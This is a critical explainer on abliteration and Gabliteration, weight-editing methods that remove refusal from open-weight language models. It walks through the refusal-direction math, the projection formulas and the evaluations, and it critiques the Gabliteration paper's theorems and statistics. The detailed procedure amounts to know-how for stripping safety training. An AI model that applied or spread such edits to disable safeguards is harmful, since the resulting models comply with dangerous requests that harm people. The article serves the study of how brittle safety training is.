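# Gabliteration: removing refusal from language models by editing several directions in their weights

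## What is the refusal direction, and what happens when it is removed?

Gabliteration is a method for editing a language model so that it stops refusing requests. Gökdeniz Gülmez published it in December 2025 as an extension of abliteration, an older method that removes a single "refusal direction" from a model. Both methods build on a finding from 2024. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, largely stopped thirteen chat models from refusing by deleting one direction from each model's internal states.

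### Open weights and trained refusal

A language model consists mostly of weights, billions of numbers that determine how it turns input text into output text. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their leading models on their own servers. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma are families of open-weight models. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone can download a model, run it on their own machine and change it. Developers cannot see what people ask a downloaded copy, as Michigan Public reported in *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026).

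Language models learn to refuse late in training. A base model, which has only learned to predict text, does not follow instructions and may well respond to a question with another question. Developers then fine-tune it (train it further on chosen examples) until it holds a conversation, carries out harmless requests and declines the ones they regard as harmful. Some harmful requests still get through, and users complain about refusals of innocent ones.

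People often get around refusal with jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to trick the model into answering. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, distinguishes jailbreaks from edits to the weights that remove refusal. Jailbreaks take some skill to write, and a provider may patch them. Editing the weights permanently makes the model comply with plain requests, and anyone can share copies of the edited model.

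A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, typically a list of a few thousand numbers. A stack of layers then updates this vector. In each layer, two parts read the vector and add their results to it: an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token on its own. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream, and its value at a given layer is the token's hidden state.

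A hidden state is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and many researchers suspect that directions in that space represent properties of the text. The further a hidden state lies along the direction for positive sentiment, for example, the more strongly the model represents the text as positive. Earlier work found such directions for sentiment, truth and the language of the text.

### One direction, two tests

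Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for one that governs refusal. They ran each model on a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones, recorded the hidden states, and took the difference in means:

d = (average hidden state on harmful prompts) − (average hidden state on harmless prompts)

Averaging mostly removes the particulars of individual prompts, such as phishing in one and burglary in another, and leaves whatever the harmful prompts share that the harmless ones lack. That could be almost anything, including a difference in tone or sentence length. A difference in means is only a correlation, so the paper's case depends on what happened when the researchers intervened.

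In their first test they removed the direction. Write r for d scaled to length one. The product rᵀx measures how far a hidden state x lies along r, and subtracting that much of r leaves a vector with no component along it:

x′ = x − r(rᵀx)

Arditi and colleagues applied this "directional ablation" to thirteen chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3), ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They removed the direction at every layer and every token while each model ran, and tested the models on 100 harmful instructions that they had not used to find the direction. The unaltered models refused nearly all of these instructions. Removing the direction reduced refusals and produced unsafe answers in all thirteen models. For Llama-3 8B, the share of answers containing a stock refusal phrase dropped from 95% to 1%, and the share that a separate classifier judged safe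 dropped from 97% to 15%.

Two measures are needed because each misleads on its own. When asked for irrefutable proof that the Earth is flat, an edited Llama-3 70B explained that it is round, an answer with no refusal phrase and no harm. An edited Gemma 7B answered a request for a bomb tutorial with a recipe of baking soda, citric acid and Epsom salt, which makes roughly a bath bomb. Conversely, an edited Qwen 72B said it could not help with a break-in and then outlined one. Counting refusal phrases is therefore a better measure of whether a model declines than of whether it does harm.

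In the second test, the researchers instead added d to the hidden states at a single layer while the models processed 100 harmless instructions, and the models began to refuse them. When asked for three benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that such information could be dangerous because poses put strain on the body.

Together, the tests support the claim that removing the direction suppresses refusal in these models and adding it causes refusal. They do not rule out other causes within the models, and later researchers have reported several directions that can cause refusal.

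An edited Llama-3 8B could still repeat a refusal sentence word for word when asked, so the edit doesn't merely stop the model from producing phrases such as "I cannot". In the base versions of four models, before any safety training, harmful prompts already pushed hidden states along the same direction. This suggests that safety training connects refusal to a distinction the model had already learned. In Qwen 1.8B, adding a nonsense string that works as a jailbreak to the end of a harmful request strongly suppressed activation along the direction, while random strings of the same length left it high.

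### Making the removal permanent

Directional ablation requires intervening on the model every time it runs. Arditi and colleagues showed that a one-time change to the weights, which they called "weight orthogonalization", has exactly the same effect.

The argument relies on the residual stream being a running sum. Everything in it arrives through a known set of weight matrices: those that turn tokens into their first vectors, and the output matrices of the attention blocks and MLPs. If none of them can add anything along r, the sum never acquires a component along r, and there is nothing left to remove. So one applies to each such matrix W the same subtraction as before:

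W′ = W − r rᵀW

(Any constant terms that a layer adds need the same treatment.)

A toy model with hidden states of three numbers shows the arithmetic. Let r = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length one, and let the matrix W have columns (5, 5, 2) and (4, −3, 1). The output of W is the sum of its columns, each multiplied by the corresponding input number.

The first column lies 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 + 0 × 2 = 7 units along r. Subtracting 7r, which is (4.2, 5.6, 0), leaves (0.8, −0.6, 2). The second column lies 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0 units along r, so it doesn't change. For the inputs 3 and 1, the old matrix gives (19, 12, 7), which lies 21 units along r. The new one gives (6.4, −4.8, 7), which lies 0.6 × 6.4 − 0.8 × 4.8 = 0 units along r. Any other pair of inputs would also give zero, because both new columns are perpendicular to r, and so is any mixture of them. The third number in the output stays the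 same because r's third entry is 0.

Intuitively, removing r should do little damage to a real model's other behaviours because r is only one direction among thousands, but some of those behaviours may also use r.

### Harmful requests and system prompts

Arditi and colleagues compared the weight edit with known jailbreaks on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. They used HarmBench's classifier to check whether each answer did what the request asked. The figures below are the percentage of requests for which it did. A system prompt is a block of standing instructions placed before the user's message.

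| Model | Original | Edited, default system prompt | Edited, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

On Qwen, the edit did about as well as an attack that searches for a new adversarial string for every request. On Llama-2, the default system prompt, which tells the model at length to be safe, blocked most of the effect. The prompt's wording alone doesn't explain the difference, because the same text barely changed the results of the edited Qwen models. Llama-2 seems to respond more to system prompts in general, for reasons the researchers left open. This complicates the simple claim that one direction controls refusal, since an edited Llama-2 could still decline most harmful requests when its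 instructions told it to be safe. The system prompt offers little protection, however, because anyone who has the weights can change it.

### What else changed

To check whether removing refusal damaged the models' other abilities, Arditi and colleagues ran the original and edited versions of all thirteen models on general benchmarks covering knowledge, science questions, school mathematics and common sense. Most scores rose or fell by about a point, which is within the noise. Qwen 7B was the clearest exception. It fell from 48.1 to 41.8 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 56.8 to 54.8 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Yi 34B had smaller losses on two tests.

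Removing the refusal direction did, however, lower scores on TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether a model avoids repeating popular falsehoods. Scores fell on all thirteen models, by between 1.0 points (Llama-2 70B) and 5.9 points (Yi 6B). The researchers attribute this to the benchmark's questions, which touch on conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation and so are close to the kinds of requests that models refuse.

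That is plausible, but their own example suggests the effect is a bit broader. Asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama-3 8B did not refuse. It corrected the premise, explaining that no conclusive evidence supports it. The edited version called it "the eternal question" and offered reasons why governments might keep quiet. In this example, the model lost its tendency to contradict the user. One example cannot establish how often this happens, though a drop on every model tested is hard to attribute to chance.

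Edited models also describe their own behavior poorly. When the researchers asked an edited Llama-3 8B which of five requests it would refuse, it picked the same three as the original model and gave reasons that made no sense.

### Fragility, and the limits of the finding

Arditi and colleagues presented the work at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, as evidence that current safety training is brittle. They estimated that the computing needed to edit a 70-billion-parameter model costs under five dollars. Others had already shown that fine-tuning on harmful examples removes refusal, and when the team repeated this on Llama-3 8B, it worked at least as well as their own method. But the weight edit requires only harmful questions, whereas fine-tuning also requires harmful answers to train on. The researchers argued that because refusal was already so easy to remove from open-weight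 models, their method made this only marginally easier and did not substantially change the risk of releasing such models.

They cautioned that the result might not hold for larger, proprietary or future models. Their method for finding the direction relied on rules of thumb, and they described the paper as "more of an existence proof" than a careful study of how best to extract it. They considered all their measures of coherence flawed in some way. They also declined to say what the direction means. "Refusal direction" describes the effect of removing or adding it, and the model may be representing something like "harm" or "danger". I think this last caveat is the one most often forgotten, probably because the name is so convenient.

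### Where the word "abliteration" comes from

Arditi and colleagues developed the method, but the name "abliteration" apparently came from hobbyists who took it up. Gülmez mistakenly credits the term to Arditi and colleagues, whose paper never uses it and instead uses the terms "directional ablation" and "weight orthogonalization". legost.in's entry for *abliterate*, which reproduces Wiktionary, explains the word as a blend of "ablate" and "obliterate" and attributes it to a Reddit user, FailSpai, in early 2024. Anyone can edit Wiktionary, so it is limited evidence for who used the word first.

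Academics have since adopted the term "abliteration". In *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, Truong (2026) defines it as projecting weight matrices orthogonal to an extracted refusal direction, which is the same as the 2024 edit. Other groups have reproduced the effect. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025), the standard edit cut refusal rates by 70 to 80 percentage points in models without special protection.

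Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, listed over 6,000 abliterated models by May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to Michigan Public. In September 2025, a broader search by Sokhansanj found 8,608 repositories whose names or descriptions suggested weakened safeguards of any kind, with 43 million downloads in total. The repository count surely includes some models whose safeguards nobody had weakened, because the search terms included "roleplay", and the download count may include repeat downloads by the same person. The behavioural result is more solid. Twenty modified models complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified ones.

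Most of the models in the 2024 paper are now long out of date, but newer safety training has made refusal harder to remove only in some cases. Young (2026) found this in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* by comparing older and newer releases from several open-weight families.

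## How does Gabliteration extend the single-direction edit?

Gabliteration partially removes several directions from selected layers of a model, whereas abliteration completely removes one direction from every layer. *Gabliteration* (Gülmez, 2025) gives two reasons for the change. First, refusal may occupy more than one direction, so editing only one could leave some of it in place. Second, complete removal can damage the model. Gülmez reports, without figures, that it often led to repetition and incoherent text, although Arditi and colleagues had found little damage from completely removing a single direction.

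The third version of the paper, from January 2026, defines the method as follows.

### From one direction to several

Gülmez records the hidden state of each prompt's last token at one layer, pairs harmful prompts with harmless ones at random, and subtracts the harmless prompt's state from the harmful prompt's state in each pair. The differences form the rows of a matrix D.

Gülmez applies singular value decomposition (SVD) to D instead of averaging its rows, which would give the difference in means used in the 2024 method. SVD finds the unit vector v₁ that maximizes the sum of the rows' squared components along it. It then finds v₂, which maximizes the same sum among unit vectors perpendicular to v₁, and so on. The first k of these vectors become the columns of a matrix R.

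The theoretical case for using several directions comes from superposition, the idea that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Gülmez cites Elhage and colleagues' *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) as showing that harmful and harmless behaviour diverge along several directions. That paper studied small networks trained on artificial data and did not examine refusal. Superposition is also a reason against removing more directions, because if features overlap, removing each additional direction probably removes parts of other features.

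### The edit, and the older edit inside it

From R, Gülmez builds a matrix P and subtracts a fraction α of WP from each weight matrix W:

P = R(RᵀR + λI)⁻¹Rᵀ

W′ = W − αWP

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged. The ridge term λ is a small positive number meant to keep the inversion stable. With λ = 0, multiplying by P keeps only the part of a vector that lies along the chosen directions. The edit applies to the output matrices of the attention block and the MLP in each selected layer.

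For a single direction r of length one, with α = 1 and λ = 0, P becomes r rᵀ and the edit becomes

W′ = W − W r rᵀ

Arditi and colleagues wrote W − r rᵀW. The order differs because Gülmez writes weight matrices transposed, so that each row, rather than each column, is a vector in hidden-state space. Transposing one formula gives the other. If Gülmez's formula were applied to untransposed matrices, it would act on the input of an attention output matrix instead of its output, and its dimensions would not match those of most MLP output matrices.

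Given the same direction, the two edits therefore change any single matrix in the same way, but they differ in which matrices they change. Arditi and colleagues edited every matrix that writes to the residual stream. Gabliteration doesn't change the unselected layers or the matrix that turns tokens into vectors, so these can still write along r.

The two methods also choose directions differently. Arditi and colleagues computed a candidate for every layer and several token positions, then tested each one. They chose the candidate whose removal suppressed refusal most, provided that adding it caused refusal and that removing it barely changed the model's predictions on harmless prompts. They also excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might only block the words that open a refusal. Gülmez took the directions from the layer where the two averages were furthest apart, without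 testing each direction's effect separately.

A small example shows what partial removal does. Suppose that hidden states have three numbers, the two chosen directions lie along the first two axes, and one row of W is (2, 1, 3). With α = 0.3 and λ = 0.1, the edit subtracts 0.3/1.1, or about 27%, of the first two numbers:

(2, 1, 3) → (1.45, 0.73, 3)

The single-direction edit completely removes the first direction, which moves the row 2 units to (0, 1, 3). Gabliteration changes two numbers instead of one, but moves the row only 0.61 units. Completely removing both directions would move it 2.24 units to (0, 0, 3).

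At equal strength, adding a direction never makes the change to the weights smaller. If Gabliteration does less damage than abliteration, this is more likely because it edits fewer layers, and edits them more weakly, than because it uses more directions. The extra directions could still help by letting a weaker edit suppress refusal equally well. Testing this would require varying the number of directions at a fixed strength.

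### The ridge term only rescales the edit

Inverting RᵀR can go wrong when the columns of R are nearly parallel, and Gülmez adds λ to prevent this. But the columns come from an SVD, so they are already orthonormal, meaning perpendicular to each other and of length one. It follows that RᵀR = I, and the formula collapses:

P = RRᵀ/(1 + λ)

So λ is not needed for stability, and raising it has the same effect as lowering α. For example, an edit with α = 0.3 and λ = 0.1 is the same as one with α ≈ 0.273 and no ridge term. Gülmez says in a single passage that the SVD vectors are orthonormal but that R is not orthonormal in general.

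The same confusion affects the paper's estimate of how far P departs from an exact projection. This error is λ/(σ² + λ), where σ is the smallest singular value of R, the least factor by which R can stretch a vector. Gülmez takes σ to be about 5 and gets an error of 0.004 for λ = 0.1. For orthonormal columns, σ is 1, so the error is λ/(1 + λ), or about 0.09. The value of 5 may come from D, whose singular values can be large.

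Gülmez also mentions averaging over several random pairings, though the algorithm as written uses only one. Averaged directions might not be exactly perpendicular, but an average of matrices with orthonormal columns has no singular value above 1, so the error would still be at least 0.09.

The method still works, but the regularised projection makes the edit about 9% weaker than α alone implies. With these directions, it is just a second way to set the edit's strength, although the paper lists it among its key innovations.

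### What the extra directions may contain

The random pairing has a more serious consequence. Let δ be the difference in means, and let Σh and Σn be the covariance matrices of the harmful and harmless hidden states, which describe how widely each set spreads around its own average. Because the pairing is random, the spread of one set is unrelated to the spread of the other, and the expected second moment of a row x of D is

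E[xxᵀ] = δδᵀ + Σh + Σn

Apart from sampling error, SVD finds the directions along which this sum is largest. The term δδᵀ contributes only along δ, and the rest of the sum comes from differences among prompts within each set, such as subject, length and phrasing.

In a two-dimensional example, suppose δ = (3, 0) and the combined spread is 1 along the first axis and 4 along the second. The totals are 9 + 1 = 10 and 0 + 4 = 4, so SVD returns the first axis and then the second, even though harmful and harmless prompts have the same average along the second. If the spread along the second axis were 16, SVD would return that axis first.

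Directions after the first may therefore reflect the variety of the prompts rather than refusal. They could still be useful, because if a model refuses fraud and violence in somewhat different ways, Σh will include that difference. But Σh will also include the difference in topic, and Σn, which comes from prompts the model normally answers, counts just as much. Gülmez reports that one to three directions typically explain at least 90% of the divergence between harmful and harmless states, and takes this as a sign that refusal has few dimensions. However, that percentage covers every kind of difference between the paired prompts, not only refusal.

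There is a similar problem in steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its hidden states. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, compared the mean of paired differences with their top principal component, the direction along which the differences vary most. On multiple-choice questions about refusal, steering a Llama chat model with the mean gave 90% accuracy, against 64% with the principal component. Principal component analysis subtracts the mean before finding directions, and Gabliteration's SVD does not, so this result is mainly a reason for caution about the SVD directions after the first.

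*On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* (Petrov, 2026) argues from experiments on one small model that harmful-minus-harmless differences mix topic with refusal, and that later SVD directions capture variation in topic. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) did recover nearly the same main direction from different samples of 32 prompts per set, but that direction was specific to the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts, not a general axis of refusal.

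Research on concept erasure, which tries to delete one kind of information from hidden states, is also relevant to how many directions an edit needs. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) restates the known result that hidden states are useless to a linear classifier for predicting a concept, meaning they can't lower its expected loss, exactly when the classes have equal means. Removing δ from the hidden states makes the harmful and harmless means equal, so removing one direction is enough to stop linear classifiers. Nonlinear classifiers may still recover the concept, and language models are nonlinear, so further directions could also matter. Those are not necessarily the directions of greatest spread.

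Gülmez also describes orthogonal projection, which removes the chosen directions and keeps everything perpendicular to them, as having a minimal footprint. *LEACE* (2023) showed that this is generally false for hidden states. Erasure only requires the projection to send certain directions to zero, and an oblique (slanted) projection can usually do this while moving the hidden states less on average. The same criticism applies to the 2024 edit.

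### Choosing the layers

Gabliteration measures the separation of a layer by the distance between its two averages:

S = ‖μh − μn‖

Here μh and μn are the average hidden states on harmful and harmless prompts. The layer with the largest S supplies the directions. Gülmez then edits each candidate layer on its own, counts how many harmful test prompts the model still refuses, and keeps the layers for which the refusal rate falls below a threshold. The final edit uses the same directions in all of these layers. (The paper gets the effect of the threshold backwards, claiming that a higher one selects fewer layers.)

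Gülmez concedes four weaknesses in S:

- It depends on scale, so a layer can score highly just because its hidden states are long.
- It ignores the angle between the two averages.
- It ignores noise, so a large distance may come from unstable hidden states.
- It treats each layer separately and can't show whether a direction persists from one layer to the next.

The problem of scale is likely to be common, because hidden states tend to grow longer with depth. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) attributes this to the residual stream being a running sum. In a simple model from *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025), every layer adds an independent vector of length one, so the length after L layers is about √L. The paper also reports growth in experiments.

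Layers typically rescale their input before using it, so the same distance matters less when the hidden states are longer. For example, S is higher when the averages are 6 units apart and the states have length 60 than when the averages are 2 units apart and the states have length 10, even though the first separation is half as large relative to the length of the states.

Despite these concessions, Gülmez offers a theorem that selecting the layers with the largest S is optimal, and concludes that the procedure is "principled rather than heuristic". The theorem assumes that a layer's contribution to refusal rises with S, which is most of what it needs to prove. The proof is a sketch that also relies on a linear approximation, and it doesn't cover layers whose effects overlap or depend on each other. The theorem also doesn't match the algorithm, which chooses the layers to edit by counting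 refusals and uses S only to choose the layers that the directions come from.

The strength of the edit varies across the selected layers:

αℓ = α₀(1 + β(1 − |ξℓ|))

The position ξℓ runs from −1 at the first selected layer to 1 at the last. The edit has its base strength α₀ at these two layers and rises to α₀(1 + β) in the middle. Gülmez argues that middle layers best separate harmful from harmless prompts and that weaker edits near the ends protect the model's input and output.

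For m selected layers, the paper defines ξℓ as (2ℓ − m − 1)/(m − 1). This works only if ℓ is a layer's place in the list of selected layers. With three layers, places 1, 2 and 3 give −1, 0 and 1, as intended. Using the layers' numbers in the model instead, such as 10, 11 and 12, gives 8, 9 and 10, which can make the edit strength negative. When ℓ is a place in the list, the edit is strongest in the middle of the selected layers, so it is strongest at a late layer if only late layers pass the refusal test.

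To motivate the rule, Gülmez considers choosing strengths αℓ that maximise the sum of wℓαℓ², where wℓ is a layer's importance and the total strength is fixed. Lagrange multipliers, the standard technique for such problems, require wℓαℓ to be the same for every layer, so a layer with twice the importance gets half the strength. Gülmez claims the opposite, that the technique assigns more strength to more important layers.

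That solution is also the minimum. With importances of 2 and 1 and a total strength of 3, it assigns strengths of 1 and 2, respectively, and scores 6. An equal split scores 6.75, and putting all the strength on the more important layer scores 18. Gülmez calls the argument informal and leaves a proof of optimality to future work, so the case for the rule is empirical without that proof.

### The preservation theorem

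The paper's other main theorem concerns damage to the model's useful abilities. It supposes that these abilities depend on a "task subspace", a set of directions in hidden-state space, and limits how much the edit can change the part of the weights that lies there. Leaving out a ridge factor close to one, the bound is

change in task weights ≤ α‖W‖ cos θ

‖W‖ is the overall size of the weight matrix, and θ is the smallest angle between any task direction and any refusal direction. If the two sets are perpendicular, cos θ is 0 and the task weights don't change. If they share a direction, cos θ is 1 and the bound allows a change as large as α‖W‖.

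Gülmez doesn't measure θ for any model or give a way to identify the task subspace, so the theorem can't be used to predict how much a particular model will lose. There is also little reason to expect cos θ to be small, because a random direction has a cosine of roughly √(m/d) with a subspace that fills m of d dimensions. If a model's useful abilities occupied half of its dimensions, the cosine would be about 0.7.

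The bound also gives no reason to prefer several refusal directions to one. Adding a direction either reduces the smallest angle or leaves it the same, so it never strengthens the guarantee. The bound limits changes to the weights, while the paper's claim is about performance. Connecting the two would require knowing how sensitive each ability is to weight changes.

The version of the proof in the appendix contains an error. It starts with a different formula for P, returns to the original one, and in its last step replaces the size of the task weights with the size of the part that the edit removes, which can be smaller. For example, suppose that a row of weights is (3, 4), all of it lies in the task subspace, and the edit completely removes the first axis. The row has length 5, the removed part has length 3, and cos θ is 0.6, so the last step requires 5 × 0.6 = 3 to be at most 3 × 0.6 =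 1.8, which is false. The bound in the main text holds in this example because it uses the full length of 5.

Gülmez also claims "convergence guarantees" in the abstract, but Gabliteration edits each selected layer once, so there is no sequence of edits to converge. Gülmez's theorem for this single pass shows that the total change to the weights is at most the sum of the changes in each layer, which is true of any edit.

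## Do the paper's results and released models support its claims?

The theorems guarantee little, so the case for Gabliteration depends on measurements. Gülmez reports one main comparison with abliteration, leaderboard scores and several smaller experiments, and has released edited models.

### Ten models and 100 prompts

For the main comparison, Gülmez edited ten models with each method and gave every edited model 100 harmful prompts. An answer counted as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I cannot". The second measure is KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the original and edited models assign to possible next tokens:

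KL = Σ p ln(p/q)

Here p is a token's probability in the original model and q is its probability in the edited one. The KL divergence is 0 if the two models are identical. If the original gives two tokens 90% and 10%, and the edited model gives them 70% and 30%, it is about 0.12.

| Model | Refusals, Gabliteration (%) | Refusals, abliteration (%) | KL, Gabliteration | KL, abliteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
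| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 4 | 21 | 0.2522 | 0.4300 |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 2 | 4 | 0.1140 | 0.0500 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 3 | 3 | 0.2922 | 0.4300 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 3 | 6 | 0.0127 | 0.0957 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7 | 8 | 0.0038 | 0.0230 |
| HY-MT1.5 1.8B | 4 | 15 | 0.0029 | 0.0573 |
| Granite 3.3 2B | 6 | 4 | 0.0030 | 0.2100 |
| Nanbeige4 3B Thinking | 8 | 11 | 0.1110 | 0.0024 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 17 | 31 | 0.0018 | 0.1400 |
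| Qwen3 4B Sky-High-Hermes | 2 | 6 | 0.0992 | 0.3691 |
| Average | 5.6 | 10.9 | 0.089 | 0.181 |

Gabliteration left fewer refusals on eight models, tied on Gemma and left more on Granite. It also changed eight of the models less, as measured by KL divergence, but changed the two "Thinking" models more while removing slightly more of their refusals.

With only 100 prompts, a count of 4 refusals is compatible with a true refusal rate of about 2% to 10%. Only the gaps in refusals on Qwen3 4B Instruct, Olmo and HY-MT1.5 (17, 14 and 11 points) are clearly larger than chance differences between prompts. On the other seven models, refusal rates average 4.4% and 6.0%.

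Gülmez doesn't report how often the unedited models refused, but other sources do for two of the ten models. Featherless AI's *Qwen3 4B Instruct 2507 SOMbliterated* (2026) reports that the unedited Qwen3 4B Instruct refused 100 of 100 prompts, and FriendliAI's *Abliteration parameters* reports that the unedited Olmo 3 7B refused 99 of 100. Both methods therefore removed most refusals from these two models. The missing figures matter more for HY-MT1.5, a translation model, and Sky-High-Hermes, a community variant of Qwen3, because either may have refused less to begin with.

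### An automated baseline

Gülmez produced the abliteration results with Heretic, a program that automates abliteration, rather than with the 2024 procedure of Arditi and colleagues. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) explains that Heretic searches over layers, strengths and directions for edits that produce few refusals and low KL divergence. So the comparison is between two tuned edits, and it can't show whether completely removing one direction from every layer does the damage that Gülmez attributes to it.

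A search of this kind produces many candidate edits. Some barely change the model but leave many refusals, while others leave few refusals but change the model a lot. Gülmez doesn't explain how the reported edits were chosen. Young, who also used Heretic, set a rule of discarding every edit with a KL divergence above 0.1 and then taking the remaining one with the fewest refusals. Five of Gülmez's ten abliterated models and four of the gabliterated ones exceed that limit.

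The baseline looks weak on at least one model. FriendliAI lists another user's abliterated Olmo 3 7B with 10 refusals in 100 and a KL divergence of 0.104, both lower than Gülmez's baseline (31 and 0.14). The gabliterated version had 17 refusals, more than the other user's model, but its KL divergence was far lower at 0.0018. Gabliteration therefore offers a different trade-off on Olmo from the other user's model and is not clearly better.

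Luck in the search may explain part of the discrepancy. Young repeated ten searches on a 4B and a 7B model with a different random seed. The refusal rate of the resulting model changed by a median of 9.4 percentage points, and in one case by 25.2. Those rates come from a larger set of prompts and a judge model, so they aren't directly comparable with keyword counts. But Gülmez gives one result per model and method, and even the three large gaps are within the range Young saw when rerunning the same method.

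### Claims without data

Gülmez states that all improvements are statistically significant, with p < 0.001, "based on paired t-tests across 10 independent runs". The paper doesn't report results for individual runs. If the ten runs are the ten models above, p < 0.001 is wrong, because a paired t-test on those models' results gives p ≈ 0.03 for refusals and p ≈ 0.04 for KL divergence. That is moderate evidence that these gabliterated models did better on average than these abliterated ones.

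The description of the experiment doesn't match its results either. Gülmez lists five models, Llama 3 8B and four sizes of Qwen2.5, but none of them is among the ten with reported results. One of the listed sizes of Qwen2.5, 0.6B, doesn't exist. Gülmez also claims to have evaluated models of up to 32 billion parameters, but the largest with a reported result has 7 billion. He gives the number of prompts of each kind as 400 in one sentence and 1,024 in another.

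Three smaller experiments are meant to justify parts of the method:

- **Finding the directions.** Gülmez reports that SVD reduced the refusal rate by 0.87 and Fisher's linear discriminant by 0.89, a difference that wasn't significant. (Fisher's method looks for the direction that best separates two groups relative to the spread within each.) Directions from a trained classifier managed 0.72. The section that Gülmez cites for these figures doesn't contain them. Taken at face value, they favour SVD over Fisher's method only on computing time, which was 40% lower.
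- **Partial removal.** This comparison is the source of Gülmez's report, without figures, that complete removal makes models incoherent. Gülmez credits the ridge term for Gabliteration's more fluent text, but Gabliteration's much lower strength is the more likely explanation.
- **Varying the strength by layer.** Gülmez reports that this reduced refusals 12–18% more than a uniform edit, with equal benchmark performance, but doesn't name the benchmarks. Since the formula only ever adds to the base strength, the varying edit may have won simply because it was stronger, unless Gülmez strengthened the uniform edit to compensate.

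### How far can the two measures be trusted?

Young tested both measures on models edited with Heretic. Young compared keyword counts with the output of WildGuard, a model that classifies answers as refusals or non-refusals, on 972 harmful prompts not used in the search.

Across 42 edited models, counting keywords in the first 100 tokens gave almost the same average refusal rate as WildGuard, but for individual models the two rates differed by an average of 7.0 percentage points, in either direction. Over answers of up to 512 tokens, keyword counting gave a refusal rate 8.4 points higher than WildGuard's, because long answers that WildGuard labelled as compliant often contained disclaimers.

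Editing seems to make keywords less reliable. Young measured the agreement between keywords and WildGuard with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Over full answers, kappa fell from 0.73 on unedited models to 0.39 on edited ones. But WildGuard makes mistakes, and nobody checked its labels by hand in this study, so the disagreement doesn't show which measure was wrong.

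Gabliteration's average advantage in refusals is 5.3 points, less than the typical disagreement on a single model. Some of these errors should cancel out over ten models, and Gülmez used the same keywords for both methods. But the errors may differ between the methods, since they varied with the edit as well as the model.

A more basic weakness is that the reported KL divergences may cover only the first token of each answer. Heretic calculates KL divergence that way on harmless prompts, and Gülmez doesn't state which tokens the reported figures cover. Two models can be equally likely to begin with "Sure" and then write quite different answers.

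Young found no correlation between first-token KL divergence and changes in ability on five benchmarks (ρ = −0.03 across 56 edited models). The two largest losses occurred in models whose KL divergence was within the 0.1 limit. One of these models, an edited Gemma 4 31B, lost 53 points on HumanEval, a programming test. Changes in ability correlated more strongly (−0.48) with a different measure, how much less likely each token of the original model's full answers is under the edited model.

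If Gülmez's lower KL figures cover only the first token, they are weak evidence that Gabliteration better preserves a model's abilities. The paper reports no standard tests of knowledge, mathematics or programming that would settle the question.

### The UGI leaderboard

Gülmez does report scores from the UGI (Uncensored General Intelligence) leaderboard, a public ranking of how much models know and how willing they are to answer. Four models have scores from before and after the edit:

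| Model | UGI | W/10 | Writing | NatInt | Political lean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 20.78 → 32.25 | 2.8 → 9.5 | 10.87 → 11.3 | 16.16 → 16.67 | −26.1 → −26.0 |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 13.1 → 27.92 | 3.5 → 8.5 | 29.92 → 27.03 | 13.76 → 13.9 | −12.4 → −17.7 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 15.03 → 13.49 | 3 → 5.5 | 24.01 → 27.03 | 11.19 → not measured | −19.3 → 0.1 |
| Nanbeige4 3B Thinking | 21.16 → 26.05 | 4.5 → 6.0 | 9.76 → 13.48 | 13.72 → 16.82 | −16.9 → −10.2 |

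NatInt stands for "natural intelligence", and a negative political lean means the model leans left. A fifth model, Sky-High-Hermes, scored 33.95 on UGI and 9.8 on W/10 after the edit, but has no scores from before the edit.

Gülmez interprets the higher W/10 scores as better reasoning, but they almost certainly measure willingness to answer. In Hampetiudo's discussion on the leaderboard's page, *Add a tab for the average score between UGI, W/10 and I/10*, a reply apparently from the maintainer explains that W/10 consists of the questions that best rank willingness, while a separate score, I/10, used those that best ranked intelligence. The jump from 2.8 to 9.5 therefore confirms that the edit made the model more willing to answer, as intended, but is not evidence of better reasoning.

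The overall UGI score is also hard to interpret as a measure of ability, because the W/10 questions are a subset of the UGI questions. A model can score higher by refusing less, even if its ability hasn't improved. NatInt is more useful for judging ability. It barely changed on the two Qwen models and rose by about 3 points on Nanbeige4, which is some evidence that the edit left ability intact.

Gemma is the worrying case. It became more willing to answer, yet its overall score fell, which suggests that its answers got worse. It also had the highest KL divergence of the ten gabliterated models. Gülmez couldn't reliably measure its NatInt score after the edit. (Its writing score of 27.03 is identical to that of Qwen3 4B Instruct, which may be a copying error.)

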